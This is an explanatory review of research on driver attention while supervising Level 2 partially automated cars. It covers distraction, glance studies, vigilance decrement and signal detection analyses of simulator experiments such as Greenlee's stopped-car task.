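# Driver attention during supervised automated driving: distraction, vigilance and situation awareness

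## What a driver must do while the car drives

Many new cars can hold their lane and keep their distance from the vehicle in front through hours of motorway driving, with little or no input from the person behind the wheel. In nearly all of these cars, that person is still the driver and must watch the road the whole time and step in when the car makes a mistake. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industries.

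Psychologists have long studied how people monitor machines that rarely fail. McWilliams and Ward recount in *Underload on the Road* (2021) that Mackworth's work on radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s showed that people get worse at detecting infrequent signals the longer they watch for them. Researchers now want to know whether drivers of partially automated cars also become less vigilant, within one drive or over months of ownership.

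### The supervising driver's job

ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) calls what a driver does from moment to moment the dynamic driving task. It includes steering, accelerating, braking and monitoring the surroundings, but not choices such as the destination. A Level 2 feature handles the steering and the speed. The driver does the rest and must also supervise the feature.

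The driver watches the road much as in manual driving, including the traffic ahead, the mirrors, the signs and any van drifting towards the lane. The driver also repeatedly checks whether the car is doing what the road conditions require, such as slowing when a queue forms or still steering along a sensible path when the lane markings vanish at roadworks. This check is hardly needed in manual driving, because a manual driver already knows what the car is about to do.

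The driver also has to notice failures, possibly without help from the car. *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024), which sets the approval rules for Level 2 systems, requires only that a car "aim to detect" the limits of its own abilities. A manufacturer may declare a limit that the system cannot detect, provided it documents the gap and satisfies the approval authority that the gap does not compromise safe operation. The rules therefore allow for failures without warning. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry body, likewise describes the Level 2 driver as ready to take control "with or without warning".

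Finally, the driver must intervene immediately when needed, by braking, steering or both. Researchers call this return to manual control a take-over. The driver also decides whether the feature should be on at all. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a digest of the SAE roles, includes this duty, which is easy to forget when the feature is available on a wet road at dusk.

Most of the time, this checking leads to no action. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one advanced system that needed the driver's input only every 150 to 250 miles on real roads. At 110 km/h, that is roughly two to four hours of checking between necessary interventions.

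### Partial and conditional automation

In conditional automation, or Level 3, the car performs the whole driving task within set limits, for example in dense traffic on a motorway, and the driver may look away. The newest edition of the scale, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes Level 2 as support with "continual driver supervision necessary". At Level 3 the driver has to drive only after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) adds that a Level 3 handover is not immediate, so an inattentive driver gets some time to prepare, while a Level 2 driver may get none.

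The levels differ in what the driver may do with their eyes and mind. Hand position doesn't reliably indicate the level, since some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel but still require them to watch. The driver's behaviour doesn't change the level either, because SAE International defines the driver's role by the design of the system. A person who stops watching while a Level 2 feature is on is negligent but is still the driver. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, summarises the role at Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor."

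The older research label "highly automated driving" does not capture this difference. Researchers used it for cars that controlled both speed and steering, sometimes when participants had to watch the road and sometimes when they could read or watch a film. Looking at a phone is a lapse only in the first kind of experiment, so an average across both kinds has no clear meaning. The word "highly" is still used inconsistently. ISO/SAE International use "high driving automation" for Level 4, where the car needs no human to fall back on, while S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) applies "highly automated" to Level 3.

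The term "partially automated" can also be misleading. McWilliams and Ward use it for Levels 1 to 3 and write that drivers must monitor throughout, although they say in their own summary of the SAE scale that the system does the monitoring at Level 3. For any study, old or new, the experimenters' instructions to participants are a safer guide than the label.

For now, supervised systems matter most on the road. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same in two of its models, while hands-free Level 2 systems spread. According to the record at GlobalAutoRegs, when a UN working party adopted draft changes to Regulation 171 in 2026, Norway's representative objected that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car might bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving.

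### Five ways of describing attention

Distraction is the diversion of attention from driving to something else. In *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) distinguish visual distractions, such as reading, from manual ones, such as eating, and classify texting as both. Distraction can also be purely cognitive, as when a driver absorbed in conversation fails to see a hazard in plain view. A non-driving task is anything the driver does that does not serve driving.

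The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events the longer they monitor for them. It occurs even without distractions such as a phone or a passenger. In the laboratory work that McWilliams and Ward review, most of the decline occurs within the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off.

Mental workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. UNECE counts a lower workload among the benefits of Level 2 systems, which seems fair on a long motorway drive. But McWilliams and Ward describe the link between workload and performance as an upside-down U, with people doing badly when a task is either too demanding or not demanding enough. A low score on a workload scale therefore doesn't by itself show that a driver will perform well.

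Situation awareness means perceiving what is around the car, understanding it and anticipating what happens next. A driver might see brake lights three cars ahead, realise that a queue is forming, and expect the gap in front to close. A driver can also see the lights without understanding what they mean or anticipating what follows. Researchers call drivers "out of the loop" when they have lost touch with the situation, with the control of the car, or with both.

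Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. UNECE warns in Regulation 171 that the better a system is, the more likely its driver is to trust that it will always work and to supervise it less over time. But it may be reasonable to check a very reliable system less often than an unreliable one, so nobody can call a driver complacent without some idea of how much checking would have been enough.

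The following example shows how these differ. A car is travelling at 110 km/h with its Level 2 system on. The vehicle in front changes lane, revealing a stopped truck 150 metres ahead that the system does not detect.

Suppose first that the driver is distracted by texting and looks down for two seconds just as the truck comes into view. At 110 km/h the car covers 30.6 metres every second, so it travels about 61 metres during the glance. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, travels about 31 metres before braking and about 67 while braking, a little under 100 in all. A driver watching the road would therefore stop with some 50 metres to spare. After the glance only 89 metres remain, and the car hits the truck at nearly 40 km/h.

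Another driver might be 40 minutes into an empty stretch of motorway, with hands on the wheel and eyes straight ahead. The truck is in the middle of this driver's view, but the driver doesn't notice it for two seconds, and the car travels the same 61 metres in that time. The likely cause is the vigilance decrement, brought on by a very low workload, and a camera that tracks the driver's eyes would not detect it. UNECE acknowledges that the monitoring systems required by Regulation 171 detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement.

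A third driver sees the truck at once and understands that it is standing still. But the car has braked for every obstacle so far, so this driver waits for it to brake again without checking whether it has begun to slow. This is complacency, and it is also a gap in situation awareness, because the driver has understood the road correctly but wrongly predicted what the car will do. The terms overlap here, and I don't expect any definition to separate them fully.

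In October 2025, a Changan car in assisted mode hit a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane on an expressway in Jiangxi, China, killing three members of one family. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* (2026) reports that the car had failed to detect the trailer and that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Official investigators named both over-reliance and distraction as primary causes.

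### Three kinds of study

In a driving simulator, experimenters can put the same stopped truck in front of every participant at the same moment without endangering anyone. They can change one thing, such as whether the automation is on, and hold the rest constant, so they can infer cause and effect. Most of what psychologists know about vigilance in these cars comes from simulators. Of the 20 papers that McWilliams and Ward tabulate, 18 used one, and no drive in any of the 20 lasted longer than about an hour. Participants also know that a crash will not injure them, and they often cannot relieve boredom as they would in their own car, for example by turning on the radio.

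An on-road experiment takes place in a real car on a real route, usually with a researcher aboard. The participant faces real traffic, tedium and danger. Because of the danger, the experimenter cannot stage a serious failure. The driver may well also behave better than usual with an observer in the next seat.

A naturalistic study records people's ordinary driving over days to months, with cameras and no experimenter. It is the only one of the three kinds of study that can follow habits as they form. However, drivers choose when to switch the system on, and if they do so mainly on easy roads, comparing driving with and without automation partly compares easy roads with hard ones. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this problem in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*. Their participants commuted in Level 2 cars for six to eight weeks, and the researchers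 told them to leave the automation off one day each week so that they could compare driving with and without it on the same commute. Such differences between studies may partly explain why laboratory and field results do not always agree.

### What the measures can show

Glances are the most common measure of attention in field work. Researchers count and time off-road glances, meaning looks away from the road ahead. Sharp vision covers only about two degrees at the centre of the visual field, so a driver looking at a phone cannot see the road in detail. Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that experienced drivers can keep their lane with peripheral vision alone but respond slowly when the car ahead brakes. Drivers looking at the road can still miss what is there, so on-road gaze is much weaker evidence of attention than off-road gaze is of inattention. Crash researchers use the phrase "looked but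 failed to see" for drivers who pull out in front of a motorcycle that was in plain view.

The detection response task is meant to measure a driver's spare attention, which glances do not show. Every few seconds a small light comes on or a device buzzes against the skin, and the driver presses a button. Slow or missed responses suggest that the driver has little of it left. They do not show where the attention went, and a drowsy driver may respond as slowly as a busy one. The task could also keep a driver awake who otherwise has too little to do.

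Hazard detection is closer to what a driver does when supervising the car. Participants report dangerous events on the road, such as a car edging out of a side road, and researchers count hits and misses. The researchers usually have to present hazards far more often than they occur on a motorway to get enough events to count.

Take-over time is the interval between a request or a failure and the driver's first braking or steering. In a Level 2 car there may be no request, so timing has to start at the failure. A short time does not prove that the take-over was good, because a driver can grab the wheel quickly and steer badly. Of the 14 papers in McWilliams and Ward's table that used critical events, nine list only one. Using one event makes sense because a driver who has experienced a failure will be on guard afterwards. But a single event cannot show one person's decline over a drive, so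 researchers have to compare different people, or separate drives of different lengths.

Questionnaires are cheap and need no equipment. In the best known, the NASA Task Load Index, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration on 21-point scales. Others cover engagement and mind-wandering, which cameras don't record. All of them depend on people remembering accurately and answering honestly, and a rating made after the drive cannot show when attention slipped. Researchers often give the engagement questionnaires before the drive as well as after it to measure the change, but McWilliams and Ward point out that the questions may make people more aware of their own state of mind and so alter the attention being measured.

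## Distraction during automated driving

Whether a driver counts as distracted depends on where their attention goes. Looking at a door mirror or a phone takes the eyes off the road ahead, but only the mirror helps with driving. Partial automation makes glances at the instrument panel harder to classify, because the driver may be checking that the system is still on or just reading the name of a song. Researchers who count off-road glances don't all classify these cases the same way.

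Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, cite the limits on glance length that NHTSA set in 2013 for tasks on in-car displays. On their reading, a task counts as distracting if single glances last longer than two seconds and the glances add up to more than 12 seconds. NHTSA developed these limits for people who were steering, and Vasta and Biondi suspect the limits may not suit partial automation.

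### A two-second glance while the car steers

A manual driver who looks down for two seconds stops correcting the steering, adjusting the gap to the car in front and looking out for anything new. The need to steer by itself limits how long the driver can look away. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) cites work from 1984 according to which people who steer have to look at the road and correct their course at least every three seconds.

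A Level 2 system that is working properly steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, so a glance away from the road is probably less dangerous than the same glance in manual driving, at least on an ordinary stretch of motorway. If the system misses a stopped truck, the glance is no safer than in manual driving, and a driver who looks up must realise that the car isn't going to brake before braking themselves.

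How often that happens depends on the timing of failures and glances. Suppose a driver takes one two-second glance every minute and failures come at random moments. The driver's eyes are then off the road for a thirtieth of the time, so about one failure in 30 begins during a glance. If the car needs help every 200 miles, the middle of the range that McWilliams and Ward cite, this would happen about once every 6,000 miles. Not every such failure would end in a crash. The risk falls if drivers choose safer moments to look away and rises if they look away for longer.

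### Display tasks and DVDs in the simulator

De Winter and colleagues searched the literature in early 2014, before Level 2 cars were common. They pooled 12 studies in which people worked through tasks on an in-car display at their own pace, and set each study's manual-driving score at 100%. People completed 112% as many tasks as in manual driving when they used adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and following distance but leaves steering to the driver, and 261% as many in highly automated driving.

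The 261% is an unweighted mean of nine comparisons, all from simulators. Six come from Young and Stanton, who had people compare figures on a screen. The results range from 155% to 533%, and the highest comes from an experiment with ten participants. Without that result, the mean drops to about 228%, which is still more than double. The effect is in the same direction in all nine comparisons.

But the experimenters had set these tasks, so de Winter and colleagues treat the score as a measure of workload. It shows how much visual attention drivers could spare when asked, but not how much they would choose to give a phone. Nor is the score specific to Level 2. The review included any system that controlled speed and steering together, and de Winter and colleagues had in mind a stage of automation at which the driver no longer has to watch the road all the time.

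A 2012 simulator experiment by Carsten and colleagues, which de Winter and colleagues also review, came closer to measuring what drivers choose to do. Forty-nine people drove manually and with automated speed and steering, and 25 drove with adaptive cruise control. When both speed and steering were automated, participants used a DVD player for 32.5% of the time, compared with 4.0% with adaptive cruise control and 2.6% in manual driving. They read a magazine for 9% of the time, but never in the other two modes. Instances of eating rose from 12 in manual driving to 47, and the share of time spent looking at the road fell from 72% to 53%.

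Participants listened to the radio most with adaptive cruise control (68.0% of the time), less when the car also steered (54.1%) and least in manual driving (41.4%). Drivers can listen without taking their eyes off the road, so they could do this while still steering, whereas watching a film became common only once the steering was automated too.

Everyone in Carsten's experiment drove manually first and with full automation last, so boredom or getting used to the simulator may explain part of the difference. De Winter and colleagues classify the experiment as highly automated driving, while Vasta and Biondi classify it as partial automation.

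Drivers may also spend more time looking at the same task when the car steers. In a simulator study that de Winter and colleagues describe, Barnard and Lai asked 12 people to do set tasks during manual and automated driving. While reading a map, participants looked at the centre of the road 47% of the time in manual driving and 20% with automation. During a call on a hand-held phone, the figures were 74% and 60%.

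Llaneras and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a real car on a test track. Over one and a half to two hours of highly automated driving, ten of 12 participants reached into a rear compartment, eight ate and six texted or wrote emails. Only one or two of 12 did such things with adaptive cruise control, but those sessions were about half as long, so participants had less time to get bored.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

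Vasta and Biondi limited their review to Level 2 automation. They searched five databases for peer-reviewed work from January 2010 to late May 2024, screened 609 papers and added a few from reference lists. The final set had 41 studies, 19 on roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Each study had to compare manual driving with partial automation on workload, gaze or non-driving tasks.

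The review excluded studies that covered only Level 3 or only take-overs, as well as tests of new devices and training programmes. It also excluded experiments that gave participants a non-driving task only in the automated condition, because some of these would have shown more distraction under automation simply because the experimenter had assigned a distracting task.

The studies measured gaze in different units, such as number of glances or seconds. To combine them, Vasta and Biondi converted each result into a standardised mean change, which is the difference between the two driving modes divided by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small change, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. They then averaged the results with a statistical model that allows the true effect to differ between studies. In their scoring, a negative number means that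 drivers looked away more, or did more non-driving activities, with the automation on.

| Outcome | Samples | Standardised mean change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze, all studies | 17 | −0.513 | −0.733 to −0.294 |
| Non-driving tasks, all studies | 10 | −0.281 | −0.513 to −0.050 |
| Non-driving tasks, simulator | 3 | −0.756 | −1.034 to −0.479 |
| Non-driving tasks, road | 7 | −0.109 | −0.288 to 0.071 |

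Gaze moved away from the road by a medium amount. Road and simulator studies did not differ significantly (p = 0.129), but only six of the 17 samples came from roads, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. A test showed no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones.

Not all of this shift is distraction. Vasta and Biondi counted the road, hazards and mirrors as relevant to driving and the instrument panel as irrelevant. Glances at the panel, some of which were presumably supervision, rose more (−0.655) than other off-road glances (−0.395). The off-road category also includes how widely the eyes move from side to side, so a driver who scans the neighbouring lanes more freely would be scored as looking away. Still, glances at the road and mirrors fell by 0.620, which is hard to attribute to better supervision.

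The evidence for an increase in non-driving tasks is weaker. Almost all of the increase comes from three simulator samples, whose results differ by more than chance would explain. The seven road samples show no significant change. The test for publication bias was positive this time. Vasta and Biondi nonetheless report in their abstract that drivers were more likely to take up non-driving tasks, without separating the road results from the simulator results.

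Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers in the road studies may have held back from distracting activities because researchers were watching them or had restricted their phones. That can't be the whole explanation, because five of the seven road samples in Vasta and Biondi's summary came from recordings that lasted from four weeks to a year or more, and a researcher can hardly have sat beside the driver throughout.

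Earlier field trials of adaptive cruise control gave conflicting results. De Winter and colleagues cite an American trial in which 66 drivers spent 19% of the time on non-driving tasks, whether or not the system was on. In a European trial, drivers using the system were about three times as likely to be doing non-driving tasks.

### Long glances in cars on the road

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) examines 290 cases in which drivers chose to switch off Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, during ordinary motorway driving. With Autopilot on, drivers looked down or at the centre of the dashboard more often than anywhere else off the road, and 22% of those glances lasted more than two seconds. ScienceAlert reports that the figure for manual driving was 4%.

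Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, quote the same result as a rise of 425%. About 18 more of every 100 such glances lasted over two seconds, while nearly four in five still ended sooner. The change is large, but "425%" alone could suggest that most glances had become long.

The figures for how much drivers look away from the road during manual driving may also be unusually low. Fleet Management Weekly's *Tesla drivers using Autopilot watch the road less, MIT study shows* quotes the conclusion that drivers watched the road less with Autopilot on than "after the transition to manual driving". Drivers often switch Autopilot off to take an exit or change lanes, for example, and then probably watch the road more closely than usual.

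*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, covers the moment when drivers switched Autopilot on. Glances down and to the centre of the dashboard rose above 18% immediately, so drivers began to look away without first spending a long time in automated driving. This comparison could be biased if drivers tend to switch the system on when the road is calm.

Gaspar and Carney (2019) recorded ten people over five days of driving. According to Vasta and Biondi's summary, both the average and the longest single glances at the touchscreen and instrument cluster were longer with automation. The average total time with eyes off the road did not change, but the longest totals occurred with automation on. With ten drivers, one or two people could have produced those extremes.

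Biondi and Jajo (2024) had 30 people, with an average age of 22, drive for 80 minutes on real roads. With Level 2 automation on, participants spent more time looking away from the road, and their glances at the touchscreen were longer. None of them had used such a system before, so familiarity cannot explain these differences. However, two other road studies in the meta-analysis, one by Naujoks and colleagues and one by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, found more non-driving activity only among drivers who already knew the systems.

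Ebel and colleagues used a far larger dataset of 10,139 periods of touchscreen use, recorded in more than 100 cars from Mercedes-Benz's internal test fleet between October 2021 and January 2022. A period ended when the driver had not touched the screen for ten seconds. The researchers excluded any trip segment with a belted passenger, because the passenger might have used the screen. In 714 periods, the car was controlling both speed and steering. A camera behind the steering wheel tracked where the driver looked.

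The average glance at the screen was 20% longer at Level 2 than in manual driving, an estimated 1.5 seconds instead of 1.25. The modelled probability that a spell included a glance of more than two seconds roughly doubled, from about 28% in manual driving to 59% at Level 2. The odds were 3.6 times as high, but odds ratios exaggerate the increase in probability when an event is this common.

Ebel and colleagues compare their 263% increase with Morando's 425%. The two figures aren't comparable because the 263% is a change in the odds that a whole spell of screen use includes at least one long glance, whereas the 425% is a change in the proportion of single glances that are long. The odds for a spell can rise if drivers use the screen for longer, because they have more chances to take a long glance, even if each glance is no longer than before.

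Ebel and colleagues also write that drivers are more likely to engage in touchscreen tasks with automation on. Every period in the data includes a touch, however, so the data show what drivers did once they were using the screen, but not whether they turned to it more often. At Level 2, the odds of using a map were 2.3 times as high as in manual driving and the odds of using a list were 1.6 times as high, while the use of simple buttons hardly changed. Drivers apparently saved visually demanding tasks for times when the car was steering.

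### Do drivers look away when it is safe?

Saving such tasks for easier moments is an example of self-regulation, which Vasta and Biondi describe as an attempt to keep the demands of driving near a comfortable level. A driver might end a call before a difficult manoeuvre, or wait for a red light to pick up the phone. Automation lowers the demands of driving, and drivers use the spare attention for other tasks. If they do so mainly on quiet stretches and look up when traffic gets heavier, the extra glances away from the road may reduce safety only slightly.

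Ebel and colleagues distinguish three levels of self-regulation. Some drivers decide for a whole trip, for example never to touch a phone in heavy traffic. Others decide within seconds whether it is a good time to start a task. Once they have started, drivers can shorten their glances or stop the task.

There is good evidence that drivers respond to what they can see. Ebel and colleagues cite a study by Tivesten and Dozza in which manual drivers took shorter off-road glances when they were turning, had a vehicle in front or met oncoming traffic. Lin and colleagues found that Level 2 drivers paused their other task for urgent hazards. For less urgent ones, they continued the task but switched more often between it and the road. Morando, in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, found that glances depended closely on the light, on whether the driver was following another car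 and on the automation.

Even in manual driving, the evidence is mixed on whether drivers take the demands of the road into account before starting another task. Horrey and Lesch found that drivers knew well which situations were demanding but took little account of this when they decided to start a task.

A further problem with partial automation is that it can make a drive easier without making it safer to the same degree. A driver who no longer steers through a bend has less to do, but still has to notice if the car begins to leave its lane. Ebel's data allow a rough test of whether drivers judge how safe it is to look away. If they do, long glances should become rarer at high speed and in bends, whether or not the automation is on. The table gives the chance that a spell of touchscreen use includes a glance longer than two seconds, calculated from the published coefficients of Ebel's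 model.

| Road and speed | Manual driving | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, up to 50 km/h | 37% | 61% |
| Straight, 50 to 100 km/h | 29% | 65% |
| Straight, over 100 km/h | 25% | 52% |
| Curved, up to 50 km/h | 27% | 37% |
| Curved, 50 to 100 km/h | 17% | 43% |
| Curved, over 100 km/h | 9% | 65% |

As predicted, manual drivers took fewer long glances the faster they went, and fewer still in bends. Level 2 drivers were less consistent. They took fewer long glances in slower bends, but in fast bends they were about seven times as likely as manual drivers to take one. Some of these groups contain only 30 to 50 spells, so the 65% is uncertain, though the difference from manual driving in fast bends is statistically significant. The drivers were Mercedes-Benz employees with special licences for prototypes. They may trust the steering more than most people do, and that trust may be justified.

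This pattern suggests that drivers respond largely to how much work they have to do. Once the car steers itself through a bend, the bend no longer makes them keep their eyes on the road. This is still self-regulation, but it gives much less protection than the safety argument requires.

In Morando's Tesla data, glances at the road lasted about as long with Autopilot as without it, so drivers did not make up for long glances away by watching the road for longer in between. They also looked at mirrors and side windows less often with Autopilot, which may only mean that they changed lanes less.

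In an older test-track study, which de Winter and colleagues review, Omae and colleagues had 30 people ride in a real automated car and warned them that the steering might fail and require them to intervene. Eight fell asleep. Others read, used their phones or leaned out of the window, and explained that the task was boring and they had nothing to do. Those who slept had probably not judged the danger, unless they didn't believe the warning or thought a test track was harmless.

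Boredom fits the other half of Vasta and Biondi's account, in which drivers look for something to do because supervising is too easy. They point out that workload did not differ overall between the two modes in their meta-analysis, as one would expect if drivers had added to it with other activities. The result would be the same if automation had never lowered workload, so it does not favor either explanation.

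Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, found that drivers gave some of their spare attention to roadside billboards. Twenty-seven people drove a simulator along a straight road past billboards with company logos, for ten minutes with automation and ten minutes without. With automation, they were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise the logos in a surprise test afterwards, so they had taken in what they saw. This was a fairly harmless use of attention on a straight road with no car in front. The experiment included no hazards, so it did not test whether the drivers would have stopped in time.

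Ebel and colleagues conclude that regulators should adjust fixed limits such as NHTSA's to the level of automation. They acknowledge that this conclusion assumes drivers kept their driving equally safe in all conditions. That assumption is the point in dispute, and their measurements of touches, glances, speed and steering cannot settle it. Settling it would require a record of where drivers were looking when they needed to intervene, over enough miles to include many such moments.

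Even careful drivers can only judge whether it looks safe to take their eyes off the road. They may not see a stopped truck hidden behind the vehicle ahead until that vehicle moves aside. Choosing when to look away does little to protect drivers from such hazards, so their risk depends mainly on how often they look away and for how long.

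## Vigilance decrement within a single drive

A driver who never looks away from the road may still get worse at noticing hazards as the drive goes on. Norman Mackworth, the British scientist who did the early research on radar operators, used a simple task to measure this kind of decline.

### Mackworth's clock

Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, trace vigilance research to a 1948 experiment. Mackworth had people watch the hand of an experimental clock and report any movement of a particular size. The longer they watched, the more of these movements they missed. Such a decline can set in within half an hour.

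Mackworth described vigilance as a readiness to perceive and respond that a person need not be conscious of. If he was right, drivers may lose vigilance without noticing, and feeling alert is a poor guide to how well they are watching. Lisanne Bainbridge applied his findings to automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that engineers were assigning former operators to monitor machines, although even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch on something that hardly ever changes.

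Vigilance doesn't decline in every task. Cabrall and colleagues reviewed the most-cited vigilance research of each decade since the 1940s and listed 18 features of the situations in which it does. In these situations, the watch is long and monotonous. The signals are rare, brief, hard to perceive, and unpredictable in time and place. Harmless events are frequent and look much like the signals, and the watcher has to compare them from memory. The watcher is alone and gets no feedback on their performance.

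A Level 2 drive on a quiet motorway shares many features with tasks in which vigilance declines. The system seldom fails, the driver cannot predict when it will, and there is little to do in between. A driver who has stopped noticing hazards also gets no feedback until one of them matters. Driving differs from these tasks in some ways, however. A stopped truck in clear weather is easy to see and stays in view, and many drivers have a passenger or a radio. Psychologists disagree about whether vigilance declines because people have too little to do or because constant watching exhausts them.

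### Missing hazards or growing cautious

A driver who reports fewer hazards late in a drive may have become worse at telling hazards from harmless events, or may still tell them apart as well as before but want more evidence before reacting. Researchers use signal detection theory to separate these explanations, counting both hits (responses to real hazards) and false alarms (responses to harmless events).

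The theory assumes that every event gives the driver some impression of danger, and that its strength varies from one occasion to the next. Hazards give stronger impressions on average, but some harmless events give stronger impressions than some hazards. The driver responds whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impression from a hazard and the average from a harmless event, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A driver with a higher criterion is more reluctant to call something a hazard.

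If H is the proportion of hazards that the driver responds to and F is the proportion of harmless events that the driver responds to, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.64 for 5%. The formulas assume that both kinds of impression follow a normal curve with the same spread.

Suppose a driver detects 90% of hazards and responds to 5% of harmless events at the start of a drive, but detects only 63% of hazards by the end. We would need the false alarm rate at the end of the drive to tell whether the driver has become worse at distinguishing hazards from harmless events or less willing to respond to either.

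| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the drive | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| End, if false alarms stay the same | 63% | 5% | 1.98 | 0.66 |
| End, if false alarms fall too | 63% | about 0.5% | 2.93 | 1.13 |

If false alarms stay at 5%, the driver has lost about a third of the original sensitivity. The criterion also rises, but only because the midpoint it is measured from has moved. The driver still responds to harmless events as readily as before. If false alarms fall to about 0.5%, sensitivity is unchanged and the driver has only become more cautious.

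The formulas can be misleading if attention comes and goes. Suppose the same driver is inattentive during 30% of events and responds to none of them, but otherwise performs as at the start. Hits again fall to 63% (70% of 90%), and false alarms fall to 3.5%. The formula then gives a sensitivity of 2.14, which looks like a considerable loss, although the driver can still tell hazards from harmless events as well as before when paying attention.

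Psychologists can distinguish such lapses from a loss of sensitivity by varying the strength of the signals. Someone who has lost sensitivity mainly misses faint signals, while someone in a lapse misses obvious ones too. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* used this method to compare the first and last parts of a visual task with 99 young adults, and found evidence of greater caution, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses in the last part.

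In another laboratory task, 56 people watched a stream of grey images, most lasting 0.8 seconds, and responded to the few that lasted 1.2 seconds. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* reports that sensitivity fell and the criterion rose as the task went on. These two measures alone cannot show how much of the fall in sensitivity came from lapses.

A driver who has become slightly worse at fine visual judgements will still notice a truck stopped in the lane ahead, but one whose attention has lapsed may not.

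### Greenlee's stopped cars

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton adapted the classic watch-keeping task to a driving simulator. Participants (22, according to McWilliams and Ward) spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that controlled its own steering and speed. The car passed vehicles stopped at junctions. Most had stopped safely, but a few stuck out into the participant's lane. The automation could not detect these, and participants had to press a button whenever they saw one.

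Over the drive, detections fell by roughly 30% and reactions slowed. False alarms stayed about the same, as in the second row of the table above, so the participants had probably become less sensitive and not just more cautious. They also found monitoring demanding and stressful, and had trouble staying engaged.

The same three researchers then ran a larger version with 60 licensed drivers, mostly students, whose average age was just under 20. They took away the drivers' phones and watches and didn't tell them how long the drive would last. The simulated car travelled at 60 mph (97 km/h) along a straight rural road in fog. Each stopped car came into view 53 metres ahead and disappeared after a third of a second. The dangerous ones, about 5% of the total, stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane.

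The researchers also varied the difficulty of the monitoring task. Half of the participants passed a stopped car every two seconds, and the other half every four seconds. Within each group, the cars alternated between sides of the road for half of the participants and appeared on a random side for the rest. Participants detected fewer hazards when they passed cars more often and when the side was unpredictable. But participants given the harder versions did not rate the task as more demanding, which suggests that drivers may not notice when they are monitoring poorly.

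Detections fell again during the 40 minutes, and the only significant drop came between the first and second ten-minute periods. Most of the decline also came early in the older laboratory work that McWilliams and Ward review. If the same is true on the road, most of the loss would occur within a half-hour commute, and a rest stop every two hours would come too late to prevent it.

Detections fell by 20% in the hardest version and by 6% in the easiest between the first ten minutes and the last ten. The difference between versions was not statistically significant, but with only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

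This time, false alarms fell as well, so the participants had become more cautious. Sensitivity also declined, but time had a larger effect on caution (partial eta squared = 0.17) than on sensitivity (0.06). Partial eta squared is the share of otherwise unexplained variation that an effect accounts for.

The researchers suspect that their training caused some of the extra caution. In the practice drive, 10% of the stopped cars were dangerous, compared with 5.33% in the main drive. Participants may have started out expecting too many hazards and then adjusted.

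Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If p is the proportion of events that are hazards, a driver who wants to make as few errors as possible should set the criterion at

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

For a driver with a sensitivity of 2.93, the best criterion is 0.75 when 10% of the cars are dangerous and 0.98 when 5.33% are. The expected hit rate falls from 76% to 68%, even though the driver's sensitivity is unchanged. Part of the early drop in detections could therefore come from participants learning how rare the hazards were, but that doesn't explain the loss of sensitivity.

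Real failures are much rarer than the hazards in this experiment, so by the same reasoning an experienced driver should be very slow to suspect one. But the formula treats a missed hazard and a false alarm as equally bad. On a motorway, touching the brake unnecessarily usually does little harm, while missing a stopped truck can be fatal, so drivers should be much readier to respond than the formula implies.

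These two experiments had no manual driving for comparison, so their results could have come from the long period of monitoring rather than from the automation. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) compared the two modes in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. Participants again watched for dangerously stopped vehicles. According to a summary by Jalal Eddine and colleagues, their performance did not change over time in manual driving, but with partial automation they made more false alarms and became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones. The article's title calls the decrement "more severe" under automation, so there may also have been a small one in manual driving.

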